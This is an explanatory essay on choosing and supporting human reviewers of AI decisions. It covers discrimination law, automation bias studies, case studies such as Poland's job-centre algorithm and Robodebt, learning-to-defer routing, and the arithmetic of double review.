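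A selection test can favour one age group even if nobody asks candidates their age. Fluid intelligence and working memory decline on average during adulthood, while knowledge tends to last much longer, so a reasoning test may favour younger candidates in a way that a test of benefit law may not. US age discrimination law protects people aged 40 and over, and lets an employer defend a test as based on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims over age. EU law protects younger people as well, so an employer there might also have to justify requiring ten years' experience.

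Selecting people for their attitudes to AI can also disadvantage a protected group, even though a low opinion of chatbots isn't a protected characteristic. Surveys often find that men are more favourable to AI than women, so a questionnaire that rewards scepticism could pass a smaller share of men, whom discrimination law also protects. If men scored just 0.2 standard deviations lower, a cutoff that passed 20% of women would pass about 15% of men, a ratio of 0.74. Some people object to AI on religious or philosophical grounds, so a question about attitudes may also touch on protected beliefs. Asking candidates how often they think the system is wrong is safer than asking whether society should use it.

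The demographic results of Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment don't justify screening reviewers by age, sex or ethnicity. These traits predicted performance less well than attitudes did, and the participants weren't applicants for reviewing jobs. Even a reliable difference between groups would describe only their averages. An employer who rejected someone for belonging to the lower-performing group would be discriminating directly, which the law allows only in rare cases.

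The law is clearest on genetic screening. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids employers with at least 15 staff to use genetic information in hiring or, with narrow exceptions, to request it. Employers cannot defend a genetic test by showing that it is relevant to the job, so they could not use the DBH gene to select reviewers even if it predicted missed errors perfectly. In Europe, the GDPR gives genetic data special protection, and some countries add their own bans.

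### Is it fair to reject people on a weak prediction?

A lawful test may still be unfair, and an unlawful one might do some good. The moral argument for screening has four steps:

1. People whose benefits, credit or medical treatment depend on an AI can choose neither the AI nor the reviewer, so they have a strong claim to a reviewer who can catch its errors.
2. Applicants have a claim to fair consideration, but nobody is entitled to a reviewing job.
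3. The test picks better reviewers than the employer's present method does.
4. The employer should therefore use the test, even though it will reject some people who would have done the job well.

The third step is the most open to doubt. In the earlier example, a reviewer chosen with a test of validity 0.2 caught about 25 more errors over three years than an average one. That could mean about 25 more people receive money they are owed. The employer fills the same number of posts with or without the test, so the test affects which applicants are rejected but doesn't increase their number. If its validity is zero, though, the reviewers it selects catch no more errors on average, and some applicants miss out on a job for no good reason.

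The case against screening starts from the applicant:

1. An employer who rejects people owes them a reason that concerns their own ability to do the job.
2. A score with a validity of 0.2 says very little about any one person's ability.
3. A low score is therefore not a good enough reason.

The second step of the argument is right, because a test that weak rejects many people who would have been better reviewers than some of those hired. But if the whole argument holds, most hiring is unfair too, since unstructured interviews and years of experience predict performance no better. A lottery would treat applicants more equally, but reviewers would miss more of the AI's errors, which would harm the people subject to its decisions.

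A more reasonable first step would be that an employer owes applicants the best evidence it can afford, not certainty. The employer could then use a weak test if nothing better were available, but it could not use a personality questionnaire if it could run a work-sample test instead, or get the same improvement by changing the job without rejecting anyone.

Screening for traits is also open to objection because people can do little to change them. Candidates who fail a test of planted errors can learn which ones they missed, study the relevant law and try again. Being told that they don't enjoy thinking enough gives them nothing useful to work on and no obvious way to dispute it. Reviewing skill may also depend partly on fixed abilities, but the planted-error test at least gives candidates a chance to show that skill.

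If one agency wrongly rejects a good reviewer, that person can apply to another. But if every agency uses the same test, the same people may fail everywhere. Smaller agencies may have to share a test to collect enough results to check that it works, which makes repeated rejection more likely. Agencies could reduce the harm by letting people retake the test with new cases and by discarding old scores.

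### Who gains when applicants fake their answers?

Questionnaires are also unfair to honest applicants. Suppose one applicant in five exaggerates enough to raise their score by a full standard deviation, exaggeration is unrelated to reviewing skill, and the employer hires the top fifth. The exaggerators would get about 46% of the posts, and an honest applicant's chance of being hired would fall from 20% to about 14%.

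The employer might never notice the faking, because the gain in errors caught would fall only from 4.2 percentage points to about 3.8 if honest answers have a validity of 0.2. It could correctly report that its questionnaire still works even though nearly half the people it hired had misrepresented themselves to get a job that depends on honest judgment. Applicants can cheat on ability tests too, but supervision largely prevents that.

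### Would a uniform pool of reviewers be less legitimate?

Even if each rejection were fair, the selected reviewers might be too alike. In the half-standard-deviation example, if equal numbers from both groups apply, the lower-scoring group gets only 31% of the posts. Laux and Ruschemeier list both greater diversity within teams and testing people before selection as ways to reduce bias, but an employer who tries both may find that they conflict.

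Accuracy and representation both matter to legitimacy, but a test score measures only accuracy. People who lose a benefit may find it harder to accept the ruling if the reviewers all come from backgrounds unlike their own. They may also have a practical objection, since reviewers who think alike can overlook the same facts about a claimant's life. But a diverse group gives claimants little protection if it signs wrong rulings.

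Selecting reviewers by attitude is a greater threat to legitimacy because it lets the agency influence outcomes without changing any rule. An agency under pressure to clear its backlog could hire people who trust the AI and describe them as open to technology. An agency that wanted to keep the AI from changing anything could hire sceptics and describe them as resistant to automation bias. Claimants couldn't tell that this had happened, because they would see only a qualified referee's signature. Publishing the selection criteria, along with reviewers' combined rates of missed errors and wrong overrides, would make it much easier to detect.

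## Does changing the review process work better than choosing the reviewers?

Changing the process works better when reviewers lack the time, information or authority to correct the AI, because even an excellent reviewer can't make up for lacking them. When reviewers have all three, the evidence is much more mixed. In one set of experiments, giving people quick feedback had a larger effect than any realistic selection test would. But warnings, reminders of responsibility and explanations have often failed to improve decisions, or have only raised or lowered people's suspicion of everything the AI produces.

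### What a good reviewer can't make up for

The main argument for changing the review process is that some missed errors are caused by something other than the reviewer. A better process also helps every reviewer, including those an agency already employs. If Nevada needs all its referees, even a perfect selection test would not help, but a clearer display or a longer time limit could help them all. And with process changes, nobody loses a job because of a weak prediction about how well they would review.

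Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to identify those causes. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person meets four conditions, which the table applies to a referee.

| Condition | What the referee needs | What selection could improve | What the agency has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A rejection that really changes the ruling | Very little | Authority to override, and time to use it |
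| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a wrong ruling | Legal knowledge, reasoning ability | The full file, a readable display, enough time |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive and act on a decision | Possibly conscientiousness | A bearable workload, work that isn't monotonous |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to get the decision right | Possibly motivation | Targets that don't reward signing quickly |

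Sterz and colleagues expect conscientiousness to help with every condition except causal power. Expertise can sometimes add causal power, for example when only an expert knows how to intervene, but it doesn't give anyone permission to intervene. Sterz and colleagues derived these links from argument and earlier research and did not measure their strength.

Because a reviewer needs all four, a serious shortage of one limits how much the others can help. Suppose referees have time to read only half their files and sign the other rulings unread. If they catch 60% of the errors in the files they read, they catch 30% overall. Hiring referees who would catch 64% raises the total to 32%, while giving the original referees time to read everything raises it to 60%. Selection can help more when referees already read every file but don't know the law well enough to see what is wrong, since extra time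 does little for them.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline marks. Some also liked choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, though this may not find many errors. The researchers wanted ideas for better interfaces and didn't measure how many errors each approach caught.

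### Polish advisers who disagreed with the algorithm

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups with different rights to support. An adviser interviewed each person, entered the answers in a questionnaire and saw which group the software recommended. The adviser could choose a different group but had to justify the change. Advisers changed fewer than 4% of the recommendations.

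That figure alone doesn't show that the advisers had strong automation bias. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that they were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), attributes their reluctance to too much work, too little training and a lack of clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

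Many of these advisers would probably have passed as sceptics on a questionnaire about attitudes to AI. They were already suspicious of the algorithm but lacked the freedom to act on their suspicion, so they did not need to become more suspicious.

The 4% also understates how often advisers disagreed with the system. Some adjusted the answers they entered so that the software would recommend the group they wanted. An employer who counted only overrides would have recorded these cases as agreement. The figure doesn't show how many errors the advisers missed either, because nobody had established the right group for each person. The ministry had tuned the formula to divide unemployed people in set proportions, initially 20%, 60% and 20%, instead of measuring what they needed.

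*How context matters* (2025), another analysis of the Polish case, attributes the advisers' behaviour to the influence of policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It covers a single system and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Individual differences also played some part, but any adviser would have made few overrides in a job centre that banned them.

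Management can also give reviewers the wrong aim. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, and their intentions were the problem. Hiring more conscientious people might not have helped, since conscientious employees tend to work hard towards the goals their employer sets.

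Reviewers in private companies describe similar loyalties. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed 13 recruitment and banking professionals who took part in their experiment. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The interviewees volunteered, so they may not be typical, but an employer could provide that guidance cheaply.

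### Two ways of running a missile system

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS are similar air defence systems. Both can identify incoming aircraft and missiles, and can fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues describe how differently the two services used them.

The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, and its training relied on rote drills. Operators learned to react quickly and trust the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft. In some of these incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

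The Navy assigned several trained sailors to identify each contact, and its manual warned them that the equipment could malfunction. In 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew reported a descending military aircraft even though AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian one.

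The Patriot operators accepted a wrong output, and the Vincennes crew acted against a correct one. This fits the idea that an organisation can shift its staff's response criterion through doctrine and training, without choosing different people. But a few disasters from different wars, with no count of the decisions that went well, can't show which service had the better approach. Stress may explain more of the Vincennes error than the Navy's preference for human judgment does.

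### Making reviewers think before they accept

A forcing step is a change to the task that makes people think about a case before they accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forcing steps with 199 people. Some participants answered before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All three groups relied less on wrong recommendations than people who saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

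An employer also needs to know whether a new review process makes reviewers less likely to accept correct advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not make them noticeably slower.

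This suggests that deciding first can work partly by making people stick to their own answer, which changes their response criterion more than their sensitivity. If so, it has the same drawback as hiring people who distrust AI. When the AI is usually right, the wrong overrides that deciding first adds far outnumber the missed errors it prevents. In the decisions that Berger and colleagues analysed, people often kept their own answer when the AI was right, which fits this pattern, but there was no comparison with people who saw the advice first.

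Forcing steps seem safest where the AI is often wrong, or where a disagreement sends the case to someone else instead of reversing the decision. But a step that adds work only for people who disagree with the AI, like the required corrections in the annotation experiment, can lead reviewers to miss more errors.

### Do warnings and reminders of responsibility help?

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested inexpensive changes an employer could make. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants, but the researchers had set it to overrate two and underrate one for each job.

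All participants read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems made errors and that participants should check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that they were responsible for the decision under data protection law and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instruction | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job |
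|---|---|---|
| Description only | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the warning did lead people to check some things more. For the first job, they opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the group that read only the description. For the second, they spent more time on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. The dashboard's errors were visible only on the pages about applicants' backgrounds, so the extra time on transcripts couldn't reveal them.

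Warned participants also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 against 3.72, although their choices were not significantly better. The rating partly reflected how thoroughly they thought they had checked. But a warning that increases confidence without improving decisions could do harm. *Check the box!* recommends warnings in its abstract as a way to improve decision quality, which goes further than these results justify.

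The experiment may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. A warning might also work better if it listed the errors to look for. Telling referees that the tool sometimes cites the wrong state's law gives them something specific to check, unlike a general warning that it "may make errors."

Gaudeul and colleagues tried something close to a specific warning in a much larger experiment. They had 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. One group had no AI, another had a fair AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate, but this group still followed its recommendations about as often as the second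 group followed the fair AI.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the discriminatory one turned it into a preference for men. The participants had a financial reason to ignore the warning, because their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. Following either AI would have earned most of them more than their own judgment did. An employer who warns reviewers about discrimination but rewards them only for predicting performance might see the same result.

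In older flight simulation studies described by Kupfer and colleagues, people showed less automation bias when researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding people responsible did not help in Kupfer and colleagues' own experiment, and they suggest this may be because laboratory volunteers already expect someone to judge them. They also cite research in which accountability improved performance when people had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result.

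Accountability can even discourage corrections. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to write a report after every override may accept an output to avoid writing one. The Polish system created this incentive because advisers had to justify only their disagreements. An agency could remove it by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the AI.

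Practice with real failures may do more than a written warning. In older experiments on industrial process control, also described by Kupfer and colleagues, people who saw the system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Relying less is useful only if people still accept good advice, so after this training an employer should check whether reviewers are overriding correct advice.

### Explanations, incentives and feedback

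An explanation can make an AI's wrong answer more persuasive, even though it ought to help reviewers see the error. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from a machine-learning system. Their choices were significantly less accurate when wrong advice came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the fullest display made participants nine percentage points less likely to reject advice, whether the advice was correct or wrong. If referees responded the same way to 900 correct rulings and 100 wrong ones, they would make 81 fewer wrong overrides but miss nine more errors. That would be a good trade for most agencies, but not for one that added the explanations to catch more errors.

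An explanation is more likely to help reviewers if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. For Nevada's referees, a link from each statement in the ruling to the page of evidence behind it could do this. A fluent paragraph about why the ruling is right is less likely to help, because the referees may simply trust it too.

Financial incentives have had surprisingly little effect. The bonus in the annotation experiment did not improve accuracy. Gaudeul and colleagues paid participants according to results, yet those with an AI followed it so inconsistently that they earned no more than those without one. Every participant was paid this way, so the experiment can't show what they would have done for a flat fee. Both experiments were short and involved small sums, so a salary or the risk of dismissal might have more effect.

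Feedback has the most impressive result. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded people 27 percentage points less often when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. But people who discover that a chatbot is always wrong can reject everything it says. The experiments don't show whether feedback would help as much with an AI that is usually right.

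Feedback is also hard to provide at work. A referee may learn that a ruling was wrong only months later, if the claimant appeals, and may never hear about other wrong rulings. Planted errors can provide quick feedback on a few cases a week, as the fake threats at airports do.

### The effects on one scale

The table below compares these changes with the calculated gain from selection, in percentage points. Kupfer and colleagues counted correct choices instead of errors caught, so each figure for their experiment is the difference between groups in standard deviations, multiplied by the 15-point standard deviation assumed in the selection example. Those rows have two figures, one for each job.

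| Change | AI errors caught | Wrong overrides | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the top fifth, test validity 0.2 | +4 | Depends on the test | Calculated, not observed |
| Hire the top fifth, test validity 0.4 | +8 | Depends on the test | Few tests are likely to be this good |
| Feedback after each case | +27 | Not measured | The chatbot was always wrong |
| Fullest display instead of simplest | −9 | −9 | Participants weren't professional reviewers |
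| Warning about errors | +5 and −1 | Not measured | Few participants, easy task |
| Reminder of responsibility | +1 and −6 | Not measured | Few participants, easy task |
| Separate ratings instead of one overall score | +2 and +3 | Not measured | Few participants, easy task |

The last row comes from another part of the same experiment. Half the participants saw a single score for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw separate ratings spent longer on the opening screen but did not choose significantly better applicants.

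The effects in these rows are too uncertain to rank by size. The warning's effect for the first job has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +13 points, so the warning could be useless or better than a good selection test. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of four points, the effect expected from the weaker test, but Kupfer and colleagues had only about 30.

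The studies also measured different things. Being persuaded by a chatbot about physics differs from signing a wrong benefit ruling, and people with little at stake may respond to feedback more or less than referees would. If reviewers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 15, the selection gains and the converted figures in the last three rows shrink by a third. Nobody has yet hired some reviewers of written AI decisions with a test and others without one, then counted the errors each group missed.

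Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback reduced persuasion by 27 points, about five times the 5.5-point reduction expected from hiring only people in the top fifth on need for cognition. The annotation experiment is more favourable to selection, because attitudes to AI predicted errors while a bonus and early experience of wrong suggestions made no clear difference. The answer therefore still depends on which process change and which trait each study tested.

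The option with the larger effect may not be the better choice once costs are counted. Suppose a provisional decision adds five minutes to each case and raises the share of errors caught by five percentage points. A reviewer with 2,000 cases a year would spend about 167 extra hours on them. If 10% of outputs were wrong, the reviewer would catch ten more errors, at nearly 17 hours each. In the earlier example, $500 of testing per post led to about 25 more caught errors over three years, or $20 each. The employer pays for the test only once, while the extra review time is a continuing expense. However, the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study weren't noticeably slower, and a warning or a better link to the evidence takes reviewers hardly any time.

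### The reply for selection

Supporters of selection can point out that good conditions don't make everyone a good reviewer. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions about 26 percentage points more often than inexperienced ones, a gap almost as large as the effect of feedback on persuasion. Employers can't count on the full 26 points, because the figure compares the most and least experienced groups and most employers already hire people with some experience.

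Kupfer and colleagues' participants also differed from one another far more than the instructions could account for. Those who opened more pages about applicants' backgrounds made better choices, with correlations of 0.42 for the first job and 0.36 for the second. If an employer could identify such people beforehand, choosing them might help more than a warning. But the researchers recorded this behaviour during the task, and the traits they measured, conscientiousness and liking for technology, did not account for the differences between groups.

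Changing the review process can sometimes make selecting reviewers more valuable. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing steps helped people with a high need for cognition more than others. Adding such a step may therefore widen the differences between reviewers, which increases the gain from choosing well. A compulsory checklist could have the opposite effect. An employer who plans to do both should change the process first and then measure how much reviewers still differ.

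The organisational cases don't refute selection either. They show that selection fails when managers forbid overrides or reward speed, but a forcing step would also fail in those conditions. A Polish adviser who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the algorithm's recommendation would still have had a manager who didn't want the recommendation changed.

### Does selection shift the blame?

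The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The operator protects the reputation of the system and its builders, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. EDPS notes that accident investigators blamed the driver's distraction but also found that Uber had done too little to ensure that drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had also given one person the job of watching a car that usually drove itself, which people do badly for long periods.

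Selection could make this kind of blame easier, because an agency that has certified its referees as resistant to automation bias can present each missed error as the failure of a person who had passed the test. Green (2022) argues more broadly that human oversight lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then to get democratic approval before adopting the algorithm.

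An agency that selects its reviewers by testing them knows roughly how many errors they will miss. If the reviewers it chooses catch 64% of errors, it has accepted in advance that 36% will get through, and it can't reasonably treat each one as a surprise. Publishing the test results would give claimants evidence against the agency as well as the reviewer.

Sterz and colleagues offer a fairer rule for assigning blame, under which people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A referee who signs a ruling without reading the file is responsible for doing so if they had the full file, enough time and the freedom to reject the ruling. A referee given ten minutes for an hour's reading is at most partly responsible, however well they scored on an entry test.

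Industrial psychology had a similar dispute. In 1919, Greenwood and Woods studied accidents among workers in British munitions factories and found that a few people had disproportionately many. In the 1920s, psychologists began to call such people "accident prone", and the idea appealed to employers because it suggested they could prevent accidents by removing certain workers. Critics replied that some jobs were more dangerous than others, and that accidents cluster by chance even among equally careful people.

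Chance alone can concentrate accidents among a few workers. If 1,000 equally careful workers have 500 accidents in a year at random, about 90 of them will have two or more, and those 9% will account for 39% of the accidents. An employer who dismissed them would see fewer accidents the next year only because there were fewer workers.

Accident proneness has some basis in fact. A 2007 meta-analysis by Visser and colleagues found that repeated accidents were more common than chance would predict. But this does not mean that employers can reliably identify accident-prone people, and an employer who looks only at the people may leave a dangerous machine in place.

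The same mistake is easy to make with reviewers. Suppose 100 equally good referees each see 20 wrong rulings and have a 60% chance of catching each one. The ten with the best results will catch about 16 on average, and the ten with the worst about 8. If the agency also gives some referees harder cases or less time, the gap will be wider, and a manager could easily mistake it for a difference in character.

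## Can reviewers be assigned to cases or combined instead of screened out?

Yes, and two reviewers can catch far more errors than one carefully selected reviewer if they work separately and tend to overlook different things. But a second review doubles the labour, and the wrong overrides it adds can outnumber the missed errors it prevents. Sending each case to the most suitable reviewer takes less time than a second review, but researchers have tested this mostly on simulated people.

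### Matching reviewers to cases

Suppose half of the wrong rulings in Nevada rely on the wrong law and the other half leave out evidence. Referee C catches 90% of the wrong-law errors and 30% of the omissions, while referee D catches 30% of the wrong-law errors and 90% of the omissions. Each catches 60% overall, so they would have the same total score on a test. If the agency could send every wrong-law error to C and every omission to D, together they would catch 90%.

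But nobody knows which error a ruling contains until someone has reviewed it, so the agency has to guess from what it can see beforehand, such as the kind of dispute. The referees catch 75% of the errors if the agency guesses correctly three times in four, and 60%, as before, if its guesses are no better than chance.

Routing also depends on reviewers having different strengths. If one referee catches 70% of every kind of error, another catches 50%, and both handle the same number of cases, their average catch rate is 60% however the agency divides the cases. The agency could still give the better referee the cases with the most at stake.

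Computer scientists call the automated version of this "learning to defer." A system uses past decisions to estimate how likely each person is to be right about a case with particular features. It then assigns the case to the person most likely to be right, or leaves it to the AI if the AI is more likely to be right. In most of this research, people decide cases themselves instead of checking the AI's output. An agency assigning reviews would need records of how people perform when they can see the AI's output, because their skill at deciding cases unaided is an imperfect guide to that performance.

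### How much data does routing need?

The simplest way to compare reviewers is to give them all the same cases. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a team of n reviewers can handle only 1/n as many cases if every member reviews every case.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) describe a system that needs only one person's decision per case. They tested it on suspicious bank account applications with nine synthetic fraud analysts, whose errors depended on the details of each application. One model used about 2,900 past decisions per analyst to estimate how likely each analyst was to be right, and another estimated the probability of fraud. A solver then looked for the best way to divide the cases without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

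Alves and colleagues report that the system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. Compared with assigning cases at random, it reduced the cost by between 1% and 19% across six scenarios, which differed in the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake. In two scenarios, the system could not reliably predict which analysts would be right. It still reduced the cost by 15% in one of them, probably by choosing well which cases to leave to the AI.

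A reviewer who handles 2,000 cases a year would take about 17 months to make 2,900 decisions, and one who handles 500 would take nearly six years. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn while in use, from feedback that arrives late and covers only the cases sent to a person.

Systems can identify people's strengths when these are large enough. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) divided real people's image labels into three groups and added errors so that each group was good at different categories. Its algorithm learned to send images to the more suitable groups. Real reviewers' strengths may be much less distinct.

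Routing can also distort the records it relies on. If the best reviewer gets the hardest cases, their catch rate falls and a weaker colleague's may rise. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would make comparisons fairer and provide new data for the system. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists two further risks: error rates that differ between groups affected by the decisions, and unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision.

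### Reviewers who change during the day

A reviewer's long record can hide large changes in performance within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of the normal scans in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a system that divides images between a person and an AI and accounts for such changes. They tested it on simulated people whose accuracy was modelled on that of three real annotators. Its overall accuracy was higher than that of a system that ignored time, with the largest gain for any annotator being from 90.4% to 93.7% and the smallest from 93.9% to 94.8%. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

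Most of the benefit came from knowing when in a session people tend to get worse. Withholding all feedback about an annotator's recent answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. An agency whose referees tire in a regular pattern might therefore gain a lot from better scheduling, without tracking anyone continuously. Feedback mattered more when people departed from their usual pattern. But if a system stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it has no new answers to show whether that person has recovered. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use the records to monitor workers.

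### Adjusting the AI's support to current trust

An agency can also keep case assignments the same and change the help each reviewer gets. The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* varied the help according to how much people trusted the AI at that moment. Graduates each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each made 30 diagnoses from written symptoms. They answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

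When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. In such disagreements, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when a person's trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In the main experiments, the supporting explanations reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the counter-arguments reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Showing explanations all the time worked less well and sometimes made decisions worse.

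Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used a small language model to answer the science questions, with 30 people in each group:

| At moments of low or high trust | Same support throughout | Support adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions, both extremes | 58.4% | 67.8% |

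This approach improved both kinds of decision, whereas hiring sceptics tends to improve one and worsen the other. Forcing people to pause for ten seconds when their trust in the AI was high also reduced over-reliance. Telling distrustful people that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

Current trust may be a better guide than a personality trait because a trait can predict only a person's average behaviour. If half the variation in how readily people accept advice comes from changes within the same person, even a perfect measure of each person's average would correlate at only √0.5, or about 0.71, with what they do on a particular case. A measure of trust taken a minute earlier can capture some of those changes.

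These experiments don't show how much of the rest it captures. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was 0.80 to 0.95, but the researchers calculated it from the average at each level of trust, which removes most of the noise in individual decisions. They also pooled all the participants, so people who are habitually trusting account for some of the pattern. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were more likely to hand a decision to the AI if they currently believed the AI was accurate. General trust in automation also predicted delegation, but need for cognition and knowledge of AI did not.

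An employer can't hire people for their current trust in the AI, because it will have changed by their first day. Using current trust at work is also difficult, because reviewers seldom learn the right answer after each case and may tire of rating their trust. *Adjust for Trust* tested five ways of estimating trust from the course of the interaction instead. None scored above 0.5 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of high- or low-trust moments a method detects with the share of its detections that are correct. If reviewers are asked to rate their trust directly, someone in a hurry could avoid the forced pause by always answering 7.

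### How many more errors would two reviewers catch?

If each of two reviewers misses a share q of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two reviewers each catch 60% of the errors, each has a miss rate q of 0.4. If their misses are independent, 16% of the errors get past both reviewers, so together they catch 84%. If their misses correlate at 0.5, 28% get past both and together they catch 72%. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing.

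Choosing reviewers who think alike can raise this correlation. An agency whose test consists mainly of false citations will favour people like referee C. Two such referees, working separately, would catch 99% of the wrong-law errors but only 51% of the omissions, or 75% overall. C and D together would catch 93% of each kind. The advantage of a mixed pair over routing is that nobody has to predict which error a ruling contains.

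This effect can cancel the benefit of selection. Suppose selecting reviewers with a test raises each reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 64% but also raises the correlation between their misses from 0.2 to 0.5. The chance that at least one of two reviewers catches an error then falls from 79% to 76%.

Wrong overrides add up too. The next table applies different rules to the Nevada example, in which 100 of 1,000 rulings are wrong and each referee rejects 5% of the correct ones. It assumes the referees' mistakes are independent.

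| Rule for rejecting a ruling | Missed errors | Wrong overrides | Wrong decisions | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One referee decides | 40 | 45 | 85 | 1,000 |
| Either of two can reject | 16 | 88 | 104 | 2,000 |
| Both must reject | 64 | 2 | 66 | 2,000 |
| A third settles disagreements | 35 | 7 | 42 | About 2,130 |

The rule that catches 84% of the errors leaves more wrong decisions than the 100 that would remain with no review. It suits the same jobs as a sceptical reviewer, such as checking dispensed pills. Using a third referee halves wrong decisions compared with one referee, but takes a little more than twice the work. At ten minutes per review, the second referee alone takes 167 hours per 1,000 cases.

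### What happens when two people read the same scans?

Breast screening provides the best evidence on double review, because many countries have two people read every mammogram. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms and recalled 2,928 women for more tests. The second readers, who could not see the first readers' decisions, found another 82 cancers (13% more) and recalled another 612 women (21% more).

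Combining reviewers usually helps much less than it would if their misses were independent. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* found that double reading raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%. With independent misses, two readers would have detected 87%. The actual result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 between their misses. Some cancers were probably invisible to everyone at the time, and the second readers did not work entirely blind.

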